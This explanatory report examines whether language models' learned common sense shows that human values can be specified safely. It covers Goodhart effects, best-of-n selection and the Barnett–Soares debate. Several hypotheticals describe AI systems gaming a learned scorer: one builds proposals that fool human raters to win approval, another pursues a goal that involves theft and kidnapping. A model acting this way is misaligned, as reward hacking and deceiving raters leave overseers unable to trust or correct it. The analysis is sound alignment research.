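# Do human values differ from common sense when an AI optimizes hard for them?

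## How machines acquired common sense, and what this was taken to show about values

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to. Human values are one of its oldest subjects. Writers in the field use "values" to mean whatever leads people to judge one outcome better than another, from wanting to stay alive to wanting not to be bored. Many early writers thought that nobody could write these values down in full as a computer program, and that a powerful machine working from an incomplete version could do great harm while following its instructions exactly.

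AI researchers spent decades trying, with little success, to supply machines by hand with commonsense knowledge, meaning what people take for granted about everyday objects, events and other people. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how it continues, then picked up this knowledge. Some writers now infer that human values, too, are easier to learn than people had feared. This report calls that inference the commonsense update. The objection is that common sense only has to be right in typical cases, while values that guide a powerful system have to stay right in extreme and unfamiliar cases, including ones the system itself finds by searching. Whether this is a real difference between values and common sense depends partly on how well common sense would hold up in those same cases.

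### The commonsense bottleneck

Researchers have been trying to give machines common sense for nearly as long as AI has been a field. In November 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a symposium in Teddington, England. The paper proposed the advice taker, a program that a person could improve just by telling it things. In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence orders a step, while a declarative one states a fact and leaves the program to work out what follows. McCarthy's working definition was that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

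The difficulty is that someone has to supply what the program already knows, and there is a great deal of it. Even a plan for getting from a desk to an airport, McCarthy's own example, needs premises about cars, walking and where things are. Marvin Minsky later recalled that when he and McCarthy started MIT's AI project in 1959, they agreed that commonsense reasoning was the most critical problem. They disagreed about how to solve it, with McCarthy favoring logic and Minsky favoring pattern recognition and analogy.

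Twenty-five years later, programs still lacked common sense. The successful ones were expert systems, which stored a specialist's rules for a narrow domain and often performed impressively within it. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, complained that hardly any of them had the everyday knowledge that practically every human being has. He called them "brittle" because, without that knowledge, their designers could not easily extend them beyond their original scope. In the same year Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the most determined attempt to supply this knowledge by hand. His team spent decades typing in common sense as formal statements, one at a time. Cyc grew very large, but it never gave other researchers a general-purpose stock of common sense that they could use in their own systems.

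In the early 2010s, Hector Levesque proposed testing machines for common sense with Winograd schemas, short pronoun puzzles named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine must say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know how containers work. At a public contest on such puzzles in 2016, no program came near human performance.

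Language models overcame this obstacle without anyone writing the facts down. They are first trained only to predict the next piece of a text. A network with some internal record of which object goes inside which will predict the next word of the trophy sentence better than one without it, and training on enough text rewards thousands of such small skills at once. By 2019, language models with some further training on similar items solved most of the original schemas. Some of that success may have come from word associations rather than an understanding of how objects fit inside each other, so researchers built larger sets and filtered out items with obvious shortcuts. Later models improved on those too. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers could learn little about the best systems from pronoun puzzles.

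Nearly every reader agrees on the answer to each puzzle, although people agree less about common sense in general than the name suggests. The test-writer also supplies the candidate answers, so the model only has to choose the better of two.

### The wish and the burning building

The claim that human values are complex is older than any of these models. Its best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long argued that advanced AI is likely to be dangerous by default.

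In the story, fire has trapped an elderly woman in a building. Her child uses a wheelchair and cannot go in, but owns a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a separate chance of a reset for each outcome. Suppose the user sets a 99 percent chance of a reset if a coin lands heads and a 1 percent chance if it lands tails. A heads result is then kept one time in a hundred and a tails result ninety-nine times in a hundred, so the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. More generally, if P(o) is the ordinary probability of an outcome o and r(o) is its chance of a reset, the probability after the pump has run is proportional to P(o) × (1 − r(o)). The pump shifts the odds among physically possible outcomes towards whatever the user's formula favours, without understanding or inventing anything.

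The pump does not take instructions in English. The user identifies the mother's body with a photograph and the device's scanners, and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

In the story, distance from the centre is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the user really wants. The tilting of the odds is *optimization pressure*, or how strongly a search or training process selects for high-scoring options. When people leave burning buildings in the usual ways, getting farther from the centre generally makes them safer, so distance looks like a sensible thing to ask for.

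Adding conditions to the formula does not help the user much. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump has an emergency button for regretted wishes, but any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to be reset. The user therefore ends up in a future where a flaming beam kills them before they can press it. According to Yudkowsky, people fail to foresee such outcomes because they never consider plans they would find horrible, so a wish sounds safer than it is. He compares them to some early biologists, who considered only solutions they would have chosen themselves and so expected selection for small populations to lead animals to restrain their own breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, mostly of immature females.

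A complete wish would have to include every judgment the user would make about the outcome. The user wants the mother alive, but also unburned and not terrified. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching a fireman, though better if it survived. Another person's death would be unacceptable, but some cases are harder, such as a murderer who dies in the attempt or a mother who has only eighteen months to live anyway. Yudkowsky argues that the list of such judgments is long but finite, because a brain is finite. He measures its length by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest message that suffices to describe something. He concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

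*Value is complex and fragile* (2012), which retells the story of the pump, linked this claim to common sense early on. A person who asks for a cake does not have to add that it should contain no squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas. The paper argues that a mind that did not evolve alongside humans would not share their common sense, and so would not know what to leave out. This makes the complexity of values look like a special case of the commonsense bottleneck, so it is natural to wonder whether overcoming the bottleneck also solved the problem of values. A current language model asked for help with the fire in that story will suggest calling the fire brigade, not blowing up the gas main.

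### From common sense to values

Ben Garfinkel raised a version of the question before GPT-4, in an interview that the Future of Humanity Institute lists as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Engineers already train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters, and he asked why human preferences would be different.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, by Matthew Barnett (2023), is the fullest statement of the commonsense update. It defines *value identification* as the problem of producing a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. A system that merely understands human values does not solve this problem, because it might lie about what it understands or stay silent. With a solution, a programmer could enter a description of an outcome and get back a judgment of how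 good it is. In principle, one could connect such a function to a general-purpose maximizer and get a benevolent machine.

Barnett then collects passages in which MIRI's researchers treated value identification as hard. Nate Soares, then a leading figure at the institute, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, he discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out many other things Mickey cares about. A MIRI reference page on value identification listed the complexity of value as the central foreseen difficulty.

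Barnett then cites GPT-4 as evidence, since it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what its user meant rather than what the user literally typed. He thinks it can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, though only in text. He stresses that its judgments are legible, because anyone can ask it a question and read the answer. He therefore expects that developers will soon be able to ask a more capable model about any outcome and use the reply as an adequate human value function, where "adequate" means about as good as humans. He concludes that this part of the problem is easier than MIRI had claimed, and that MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is somewhat easier overall than they did before.

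Barnett's update concerns one component of alignment, and a reader can accept it while still thinking the rest is as hard as ever. He does not attribute to MIRI the view that AI systems would fail to understand human values, and he does not think that GPT-4 cares about maximizing human value or that value identification is completely solved. Much of the later dispute came from readers who missed these limits.

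MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, already suggested that machines might learn values from data. It compared values with pictures of cats. Nobody can plausibly program a rule for recognising cats, but a system can learn the rule from examples, and a system might learn complex human intentions the same way. The surprise was how early machines came to understand natural language. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected this only just before machines reached general human-level intelligence, too late to use that ability to make them safe. Some evidence supports his guess. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and his colleague Rob Bensinger has said that neither of them predicted language ability at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

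The step about GPT-4 has less evidence behind it. Barnett relies on people's ordinary experience of talking to the model, and offers to bet against anyone who doubts that near-future systems will match people at telling valuable outcomes from worthless ones. For everyday questions that seems fair, and few of his critics disputed it. He also anticipates the objection that human-level judgment is too low a bar. In his view a higher bar is unreasonable and inconsistent with the burning-building essay, where the machine has to capture the judgments "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. This is a persuasive reading of the essay, but it does not settle how good the judgments have to be once a machine searches hard for whatever they favour. Barnett mentions that worry in one sentence, under its old name of edge instantiation (the tendency of a maximizer to satisfy a goal in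 some extreme way), but builds his case on complexity.

### Knowing and caring

MIRI's side first replied that the argument misses its target, because an AI system may predict perfectly well what people prefer and still have other preferences of its own. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay, objecting that readers were citing it as proof that he had once expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He points out that the pump is not an AI. In his view, the complexity of values matters because it measures how much one would have to get a machine to *want*, which is separate from what the machine can predict.

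MIRI's 2017 agenda makes the same distinction with an example from biology. Natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but people who know this do not find contraceptives abhorrent. A machine could likewise understand its designers' intentions in full and have no motive to pursue them, so the designers must also build it to do so. Soares has long held that getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all is harder than choosing the goal.

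The reply got its slogan from the title of Bensinger's 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Barnett disputes what the slogan meant. In the passage he quotes, Bensinger describes programmers who write a goal into an early system without fully understanding human value. The system later becomes intelligent enough to see their mistake but keeps acting on the goal they wrote. On Barnett's reading, this machine cares very much about its objective, but the objective is wrong. The passage supports his reading. It is less useful for the present question, because modern developers don't write the goal in by hand. Training shapes the system's behaviour, and nobody can yet tell with confidence what the system is pursuing when it behaves well.

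Predicting and wanting are also harder to tell apart in language models than they were in imagined machines. For many purposes, a model that has learned to produce the helpful answer does help. But a model's behaviour can also fail to reflect its knowledge, even in small matters. One user asked ChatGPT week after week, for about a year, for a poem that did not rhyme. It kept producing rhyming verse, although in a separate conversation it could identify which words rhymed. An older OpenAI model without the same training on human feedback managed the task easily. The later training had pushed ChatGPT towards rhyme, though nobody at OpenAI had wanted that result.

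Critics also questioned the value of a legible judge, since a short program can dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody would count that as progress on alignment. The comparison understates the model's usefulness, because software can cheaply consult a language model millions of times while training another system, which it couldn't do with a stranger on the telephone. This is a real gain if the judgments are good enough.

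The objection examined here concerns that "if", and it is separate from the question of caring. In his 2017 talk, Soares drew the problem with two arrows, one for getting the right objective and one for making sure that the machine really optimizes it. The reply about knowing and caring concerns the second arrow. Even if that part were fully solved, and the machine wanted exactly what the learned judge rates as good, the learned concept of goodness might not be good enough to serve as a target. Soares has argued this too, saying that the hard part is to identify concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for. Barnett has conceded part of the point, telling readers that a human-level specification of values might show strange faults if a superintelligent system optimized it to the extreme.

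### Turning a judgment into a target

Developers already use *learned scorers*, which are trained models that rate options or outcomes. A scorer may rate plausibility, as when a model scores the two readings of a Winograd schema, or goodness, as when Barnett's future model rates how desirable an outcome is. Both kinds are mathematically the same sort of object, a function fitted to examples, and both are proxies for what people care about.

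The most common scorer for goodness is the *reward model*, which developers train on human preferences and then use to train another model or select among its outputs. People look at pairs of answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and if A leads by two points, it predicts that people choose A about 88 percent of the time. The scores are fitted to the raters' choices among the answers they saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores other answers.

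Developers can then use the scorer to train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, or they can leave the model as it is and use *best-of-n sampling*, which means drawing n answers, scoring them all and keeping the top one. A larger n means more optimization pressure. If the draws are independent and there are no ties, the winner on average outscores a fraction n/(n + 1) of what the model might produce. That puts the winner, on average, at the 50th percentile for one draw, the 90th for nine and the 99.9th for 999. Like the Outcome Pump, the procedure only changes which of the available outcomes is selected.

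All of these percentiles refer to the score. The winner's actual quality depends on whether the scorer is still accurate for answers it ranks this high, which may be *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the cases it was trained on. A plausibility scorer can have the same problem. Choosing between a trophy and a suitcase involves two options and no search, but a developer could just as easily sample a thousand sentences and keep the one a commonsense model rates most plausible.

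## Being right in typical cases and being right where a search ends

A learned scorer is more accurate on some options than on others. Developers usually test it on examples held out from its training and report its average error. But a system that searches for the highest score acts only on the top-scoring option, and the average error may be a very poor guide to the error on that option.

Let V(x) be the true value of an option x and S(x) its score. A test estimates the average size of the gap between S(x) and V(x) over cases from some ordinary source. An optimizer picks the option m with the highest score, and people get its true value, V(m). If the ordinary source almost never produces m, the test almost never checks it. The objection to the commonsense update is that GPT-4's good everyday moral judgments are evidence about the average gap, while powerful optimization requires the gap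 at m to be small.

### Ten bad options in a million

Suppose a machine can choose among 1,000,000 options, each with a true value between 0 and 1. A learned scorer rates 999,990 of them exactly right and rates the other ten at 2, although they are worth 0. Its average error is 10 × 2 / 1,000,000, or 0.00002, which would be exceptionally low for a real scorer.

A developer who tested this scorer would probably think it was perfect. If the developer drew 10,000 options at random, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none was bad. The developer would need roughly 300,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of drawing even one of the ten bad options.

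The machine now uses the scorer to choose by best-of-n sampling, which means it draws n options at random and picks the one with the highest score. Each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being bad. The ten bad options outscore all the others, so the pick is bad whenever the sample contains any of them. If the draws are independent, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n. The table gives this chance for several values of n, along with the pick's average true value, assuming the true values of the good options are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

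| Options drawn | Chance that the winner is bad | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| Full search of all 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

The scorer and its average error are the same in every row. A little search helps a lot, and the winner's average true value rises until about 300 draws. After that it falls, because the growing risk of picking a bad option outweighs the shrinking gain from finding a slightly better good one.

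The example favours the objection by assuming that every error is a large overrating. If the scorer rated the ten worthless options at 0.5, a full search would pass over them. If it wrongly rated ten excellent options at 0, the machine would take the next best option, which would be almost as good. An error does serious harm only when it lifts an option above the best of the correctly rated ones. But a search for high scores picks out those errors, so a scorer that made mistakes in both directions would not be much safer.

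The search also has to be able to find the bad options. If a language model never writes a certain kind of answer, the scorer will never overrate one. In the example, every option is equally likely to be drawn, but in a real system bad options might be far rarer or far more common. Nobody knows what number corresponds to "ten in a million" for a real reward model and a real search. The arithmetic therefore shows only that a scorer can be very accurate on average and still lead to a worthless choice. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice, with scorers for plausibility as well as for goodness.

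### When a small error stays small

A scorer can be imperfect without causing disaster, however hard a machine optimizes for its score, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth has pointed out. Optimizing a proxy can weaken or reverse its link to the target, which is called a *Goodhart effect* after the economist Charles Goodhart. Wentworth argues that these effects come from a failure to generalize, not from approximation itself.

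He has a short proof. Suppose the scorer is within ε of the truth for every option, where ε is some small number. Let b be the option that is truly best and m the option with the highest score. The true value of m is at least S(m) − ε, because the scorer is never off by more than ε. S(m) is at least S(b), because m has the highest score of all. And S(b) is at least V(b) − ε, again because of the limit on the error. Put together:

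V(m) ≥ S(m) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

So if the scorer is never off by more than ε, a machine that maximizes the score loses at most 2ε compared with the best it could have done. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02, however many options the machine searches. In the million-option example the largest error is 2, so the bound is 4, which gives no protection on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

Although the proof assumes more, it needs only that the scorer does not overrate m by more than ε or underrate b by more than ε. The scorer can be very wrong about mediocre options as long as it doesn't rank any of them first. But nobody knows beforehand which option will be m, so in practice a developer still has to rule out large overratings everywhere the search can reach.

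Wentworth's point also applies to *value fragility*, the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimization. The proof just given shows that this claim is false if "slightly different" means that two value systems never disagree by more than a small amount about any outcome. It can be true only if "slightly" means something else, such as a small change in a formula or close agreement in the cases people normally encounter.

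Two well-known theories in ethics are an example of values that agree in normal cases. Under one, the best outcome has the highest total well-being, and under the other, it has the highest average. When the number of people is fixed, the two theories rank all outcomes identically, because the total is the average multiplied by that number. They can disagree when a decision affects how many people exist. A thousand people with a well-being of 10 each have a higher average than a hundred thousand people with 1 each, but the larger population has ten times the total. A machine that had learned only from choices with a fixed population could have learned either theory, and no further choice of that kind would reveal which. The difference would matter a great deal if the machine could then decide how many people should live in a galaxy.

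Not all differences are like this. Someone who wants only that there be at least one paperclip has no reason to fear a machine that makes as many as possible. Fragility depends on which values one compares and how far the search goes. An assistant with a slightly odd idea of honesty will mostly act like one with the normal idea, since the same ordinary behaviour satisfies both. Only a fairly wide search will find the actions on which the two ideas differ sharply.

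Some researchers think that machine learning already solves the problem of distance, because networks that learn from data have succeeded at recognising speech and objects, where simple mathematical rules were always fragile. Sceptics answer that a network can predict very well and still treat two outcomes as similar when people would find one far worse. They add that nobody can reliably check whether a network's measure of similarity matches a person's, especially in cases unlike its training data. They compare the problem to building the longest bridge in the world. Even if standard designs had held up in millions of smaller bridges, an engineer would want at least a simulation of this one before going ahead.

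That is a good reason to want a guarantee before giving a learned scorer to a very powerful optimizer. It is a weaker reason to predict failure, because the scorer may work even if nobody has proved that it will. The commonsense update is a claim about how hard the problem is likely to be, so its defenders do not need a proof. They do need evidence about the scorer's largest overrating, and its record on randomly drawn cases is poor evidence of that.

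### How good the judge has to be

The same issue came up, in less mathematical terms, when Soares answered Barnett in 2023. Soares gave the example of Alice, who is in labour and needs to get to hospital, but the only car has a flat tyre. In his view, a model that suggests calling an ambulance has not addressed the hard part of specifying values, which is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". Answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does would not achieve this. He was not asking for a machine with better moral opinions than any human. He thinks people draw on much more than their answers to dilemmas when they work out which futures would be good, so even a perfect record of those answers would leave out most of what they use.

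Soares said that this had always been the argument, and recalled a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in support. A machine learns from people who give its proposals a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Everything it has seen is consistent with its objective being what people value, but also with its objective being whatever gets a thumbs-up. The machine can test which is right by constructing a proposal that looks good to people but isn't. People give it a thumbs-up, and the machine correctly concludes that its training rewards thumbs-ups.

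This is weak evidence of what MIRI once believed, because Soares was quoting from memory without checking the passages. The argument still adds something to the million-option example, which stipulates ten errors without explaining their source. In the thought experiment, the errors come from the people who supply the feedback. A scorer that predicted human approval perfectly would still overrate every proposal that fools people, and training a scorer on more of the same feedback would make it reproduce their mistakes more closely.

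Barnett thought Soares was belittling GPT-4, which in his experience grasps moral nuances well beyond flat tyres. He presumed that ordinary people can identify concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for. If they can, he said, GPT-4 nearly can too, and he expected near-future models to have almost none of its remaining faults. He asked Soares to name something people can do that models still won't be able to do by, say, 2028.

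Soares denied the premise about people, though he did not dispute the comparison between them and GPT-4. He answered that people cannot directly name such concepts in a form that someone could plug into a superintelligent optimizer. Barnett pressed him on whether he meant that nobody can do this or that only exceptional people can, and added that it would be a little silly to say that ordinary people would fail even if they could deliberate in groups. Soares then granted that sufficiently careful people can do it indirectly, such as by telling a machine to work out what they would want on reflection.

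Barnett and Soares disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that a model can come close to human moral judgment. They disagree about whether something that matches human judgment is fit to be the target of a superintelligent search. The prediction Barnett asked for cannot settle this, because a contest between people and models will not expose any weakness they share. Soares offered one prediction, about a model trained only on text up to 1990, but he called it only a tangential test of the ability in question. A better test would search for the option that a judge, human or machine, rates highest, and then compare that rating with the option's actual value. This would require a way to assess the value without relying on the judge.

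Barnett's complaint that a standard above human moral judgment is unreasonable has considerable merit. Any ordinary person would recognise the disasters in the classic stories. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes MIRI's 2017 agenda, which imagines a system that pursues a cure for cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. A person who read an honest description of that plan would reject it at once, and so would GPT-4. The post also cites a later statement by Yudkowsky that his worry is not about matching human values exactly, or about dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. He said he would settle for an AI that does not kill everyone, and that even this is beyond current methods. On that evidence, MIRI did not set moral perfection as its minimum standard.

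The post defines its target function in the main text as one "that can be optimized safely" and in a footnote as one that reflects the judgments of ordinary humans fairly accurately. The two definitions are interchangeable for everyday outcomes, but in the million-option example the scorer easily meets the footnote's definition and fails the main text's. Barnett has good evidence that models are near the footnote's standard, but MIRI's stories were about what happens when a machine optimizes the function.

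The phrase "above human moral judgment" also conflates two demands. One is that a judge have wiser opinions than people do. The other is that its opinions, which may be quite ordinary, stay right about options selected for their power to win approval. Soares makes the second demand, which does exceed what people can do, since a skilled salesman can fool them. A person who views five houses will usually recognise a bad one. If a program first searched a million houses for the five that this buyer would like best, the buyer would have much more reason to worry about hidden faults. People get by with fallible judgment partly because they normally compare a few options that nobody has chosen with human weaknesses in mind.

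The standard is high because the search is strong, so a developer who finds it unreasonable can also lower it by searching less. Some defenders of the commonsense update think that machines would do this unprompted. They argue that people distrust anyone who pushes a single goal too far, so a model that has learned human values will have learned this distrust as well. If the distrust makes the machine stop searching early, it lowers the standard the scorer has to meet. But if it is only one more consideration inside the score, the search also maximizes it, and may end at an option that merely looks moderate.

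### The comparison with faces

A different answer to the objection is that learned values may be close enough. Grace (2022) argues this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, using a comparison to human faces. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable.) Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile by imagining them with one component missing. Without boredom, for example, the best future might consist of one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that this shows what happens when a component is missing entirely, but little about the effect of small errors, which are more likely in a system that has learned from a lot of data.

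By the same reasoning, Grace says, one could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose does not look like a face. A child drawing from memory may well forget the nose, but image generators do not. She presents eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, which she says she did not cherry-pick, and all of them have their features in place, though she admits she once saw a face made of neon green goo. In her view, forgetting boredom is like forgetting the nose, a mistake people make when they try to write human values down from memory. Doing that was closer to the plan in 2009 than it is now.

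This is very effective against the argument from omission. Nobody had to list the parts of a face for the generator, and it left out nothing a viewer would miss. Language models have likewise learned about boredom, and thousands of other things people care about, without anyone listing them.

Soares replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Such websites use a *generator* network, which turns random numbers into an image. During training, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the website feeds fresh random numbers to the generator and displays the typical faces it produces. The website does not search all possible images for the one that some network rates as most like a face, which is the kind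 of image Soares meant.

A machine that used learned values to choose among plans would be doing something closer to that search. Its scorer would have to serve as the discriminator and stay accurate for any plan the search could find, including plans unlike anything in its training data. That is much harder than producing typical examples. When researchers adjust an image to excite a vision network as strongly as possible, without constraining it to look natural, they tend to get noise and odd repeated patterns. Likewise, a program that can write any number of average essays is little help to someone who wants an outstanding one, because that person needs a reliable way to tell which essay is outstanding.

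Defenders of the comparison have objected that "the most facelike image" is ambiguous. Setting the generator's random numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces a normal face. They also point out that many modern image generators combine a model of typical images with a scorer, and get better pictures than either could produce alone. If a machine chose its plans in a similar way, the model of typical plans would keep the search away from strange plans that the scorer misjudges.

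This is a serious proposal, and it probably describes how people will use many learned scorers. But it works by limiting how far the search can go, so it does not make the scorer itself more trustworthy. A face is a typical request for a model that has seen millions of them, but a cure for a disease or a good long-term future may have to be unlike anything people have done before. The more strongly a system prefers familiar plans, the less it can help with those goals.

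Faces are also unusually easy to check. A viewer can spot a bad face at a glance, whereas a plan may look fine and go badly years later. A bad face also does almost no harm. If one image in a million is green goo, it startles a single visitor and the developers can correct the fault. The same error rate might be far too high for a system whose decisions could do irreversible damage. Grace's green face is much like one of the ten bad options in the earlier example, because a website that draws at random will hardly ever display it. But if a scorer happened to rate green goo highest, a search guided by that scorer would return only green goo.

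Grace's wider argument concerns the distance, d, between the values an AI learns and the human values in its training. She argues that d does not have to be zero. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how a period of reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would, she argues, be no worse than leaving it to another human. She expects d to be small, and to shrink with more data, unless training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share the values it was taught. She says the question is quantitative, and nobody knows how small d needs to be.

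She is right that it is a matter of degree, but the argument depends on whether d measures the average disagreement or the largest, which a single number doesn't show. If d is the average disagreement over ordinary cases, it was 0.00002 in the million-option example, and the full search still ended at a worthless option. If d is the largest disagreement anywhere, Wentworth's proof applies, and a small d is safe. More ordinary data reliably reduces the average. It reduces the largest disagreement only if the data include the cases where that disagreement occurs, or if what the system learns from other cases carries over to them.

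Grace also says she does not know how to describe values that are close enough to human ones for training to produce them and yet catastrophic. She asks whether a slightly different concept of justice, or a little more weight on satisfaction than on joy, would be enough. One candidate is average rather than total well-being, since training examples with a fixed population could not separate the two. An AI that maximized the average might leave a universe with one supremely happy person, and someone who cares about the total would think almost everything had been lost. But thoughtful people defend both theories, so by Grace's reasoning that outcome might be no worse than letting a philosopher with the wrong theory decide.

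## How Goodhart effects grow as optimization gets stronger

In the million-option example, extra search helped until about 300 draws and then did harm, but not all errors have this effect. Some only make the real gain from a search smaller than the gain in score, however far the search goes, while others eventually cancel the real gain or turn it into a loss. The objection to the commonsense update depends on which kind of error learned scorers have.

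### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart effects into four types by how the link between proxy and goal breaks.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the goal plus some noise. Suppose people rate how kind various actions are, and some of the raters are in a good mood. The top-rated action is probably kind, but its rater was probably cheerful, so on average it is less kind than it was rated. This happens under any amount of selection, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids it.

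Extremal Goodhart needs stronger optimization, because it begins only when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Less pain usually makes an ordinary life better, but the life with the least pain might be one spent under permanent anaesthesia. The relationship may fail because the learner fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of lives, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point.

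Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the proxy directly. Patients whose nurses were kind write more thank-you letters, so the letters are good evidence of kindness. If a hospital orders its patients to write them, it will get more letters, but its nurses won't be any kinder. This failure requires neither strong optimization nor a misreading of the original evidence, although more extreme interventions can do more damage.

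Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. If a city funds whichever proposals a scorer rates as fairest, applicants will learn what the scorer likes and write their proposals to match. Even if the city chooses among only a handful of proposals, the applicants have already searched for ones that score well. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, even weak selection by the other agent is enough to turn the choice toward that agent's goals.

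Several of these types usually occur together. The regressional and extremal types depend most directly on how hard a machine searches, and most of the mathematics and experiments are about them.

### Noise that never reverses the gains

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let an option's score be S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the scorer's error. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution (bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the variation in scores then comes from value and half from error, so options with score s have an average true value of s/2.

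The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The scores' standard deviation is √2 times as large, so the top score averages about 4.58. The winner's true value averages half that, or about 2.3. A judge who could see V directly would pick an option worth about 3.2 on average.

| Options drawn | Average true value of the highest-scoring option | Average true value of the best option |
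|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winning option is worse than its score suggests, and the gap grows as the search covers more options. But the winner also keeps getting better. A judge this noisy, choosing from a million options, does slightly better than a perfect judge choosing from a thousand. If all errors were of this kind, the objection would be weak, because a mediocre scorer with a lot of search would still produce excellent results.

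### Errors with heavier tails than the values

That reassuring result depends on the *tails* of the normal distribution, meaning how quickly the probabilities shrink for extreme values. In a light-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential. Human height is an example, since nobody is twice as tall as a tall person. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is an example, since a rich person may well know someone a hundred times richer.

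Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens when the error has heavier tails than the value. Their theorem again takes a score S = V + X and has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when two independent errors add up to something huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
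- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average of V among options that score at least t approaches the average of V across all options as t rises. Options with extremely high scores are therefore about as good, on average, as options picked at random.

The effect can appear early. Suppose V is still standard normal but X follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The table compares the average true value of options at several scores under the two kinds of error.

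| Score | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed error, an option's expected true value rises with its score up to somewhere between 3 and 4, then falls. An option can score 10 because its true value is very high or because the scorer made a very large error. A true value above 6 occurs about once in a billion options, while an error above 10 occurs about once in a thousand, so a large error is much more likely. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options typically scores about 12, well past the turning point. The highest-scoring of a million typically scores over 100, and its true value averages only about 0.03.

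"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome. The search accomplishes nothing, but it yields an average option rather than a terrible one. The million-option example ended worse because its overrated options were also worthless. The theorem would describe a disaster only if the average option were disastrous. That may be true of large-scale plans, since most ways of rearranging the world would be bad for the people in it.

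Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If the true value V has no upper limit and the error X has a light enough tail (the ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) must go to zero), the average value of the selected options rises without limit as selection gets stronger. Whether the search is wasted or brings unlimited gains therefore depends on errors so rare that an ordinary test hardly ever samples them. If the true values have the heavier tail, very high scores also come mostly from very good options. Someone who thinks that a few possible futures are vastly better than the rest has some reason to hope for this.

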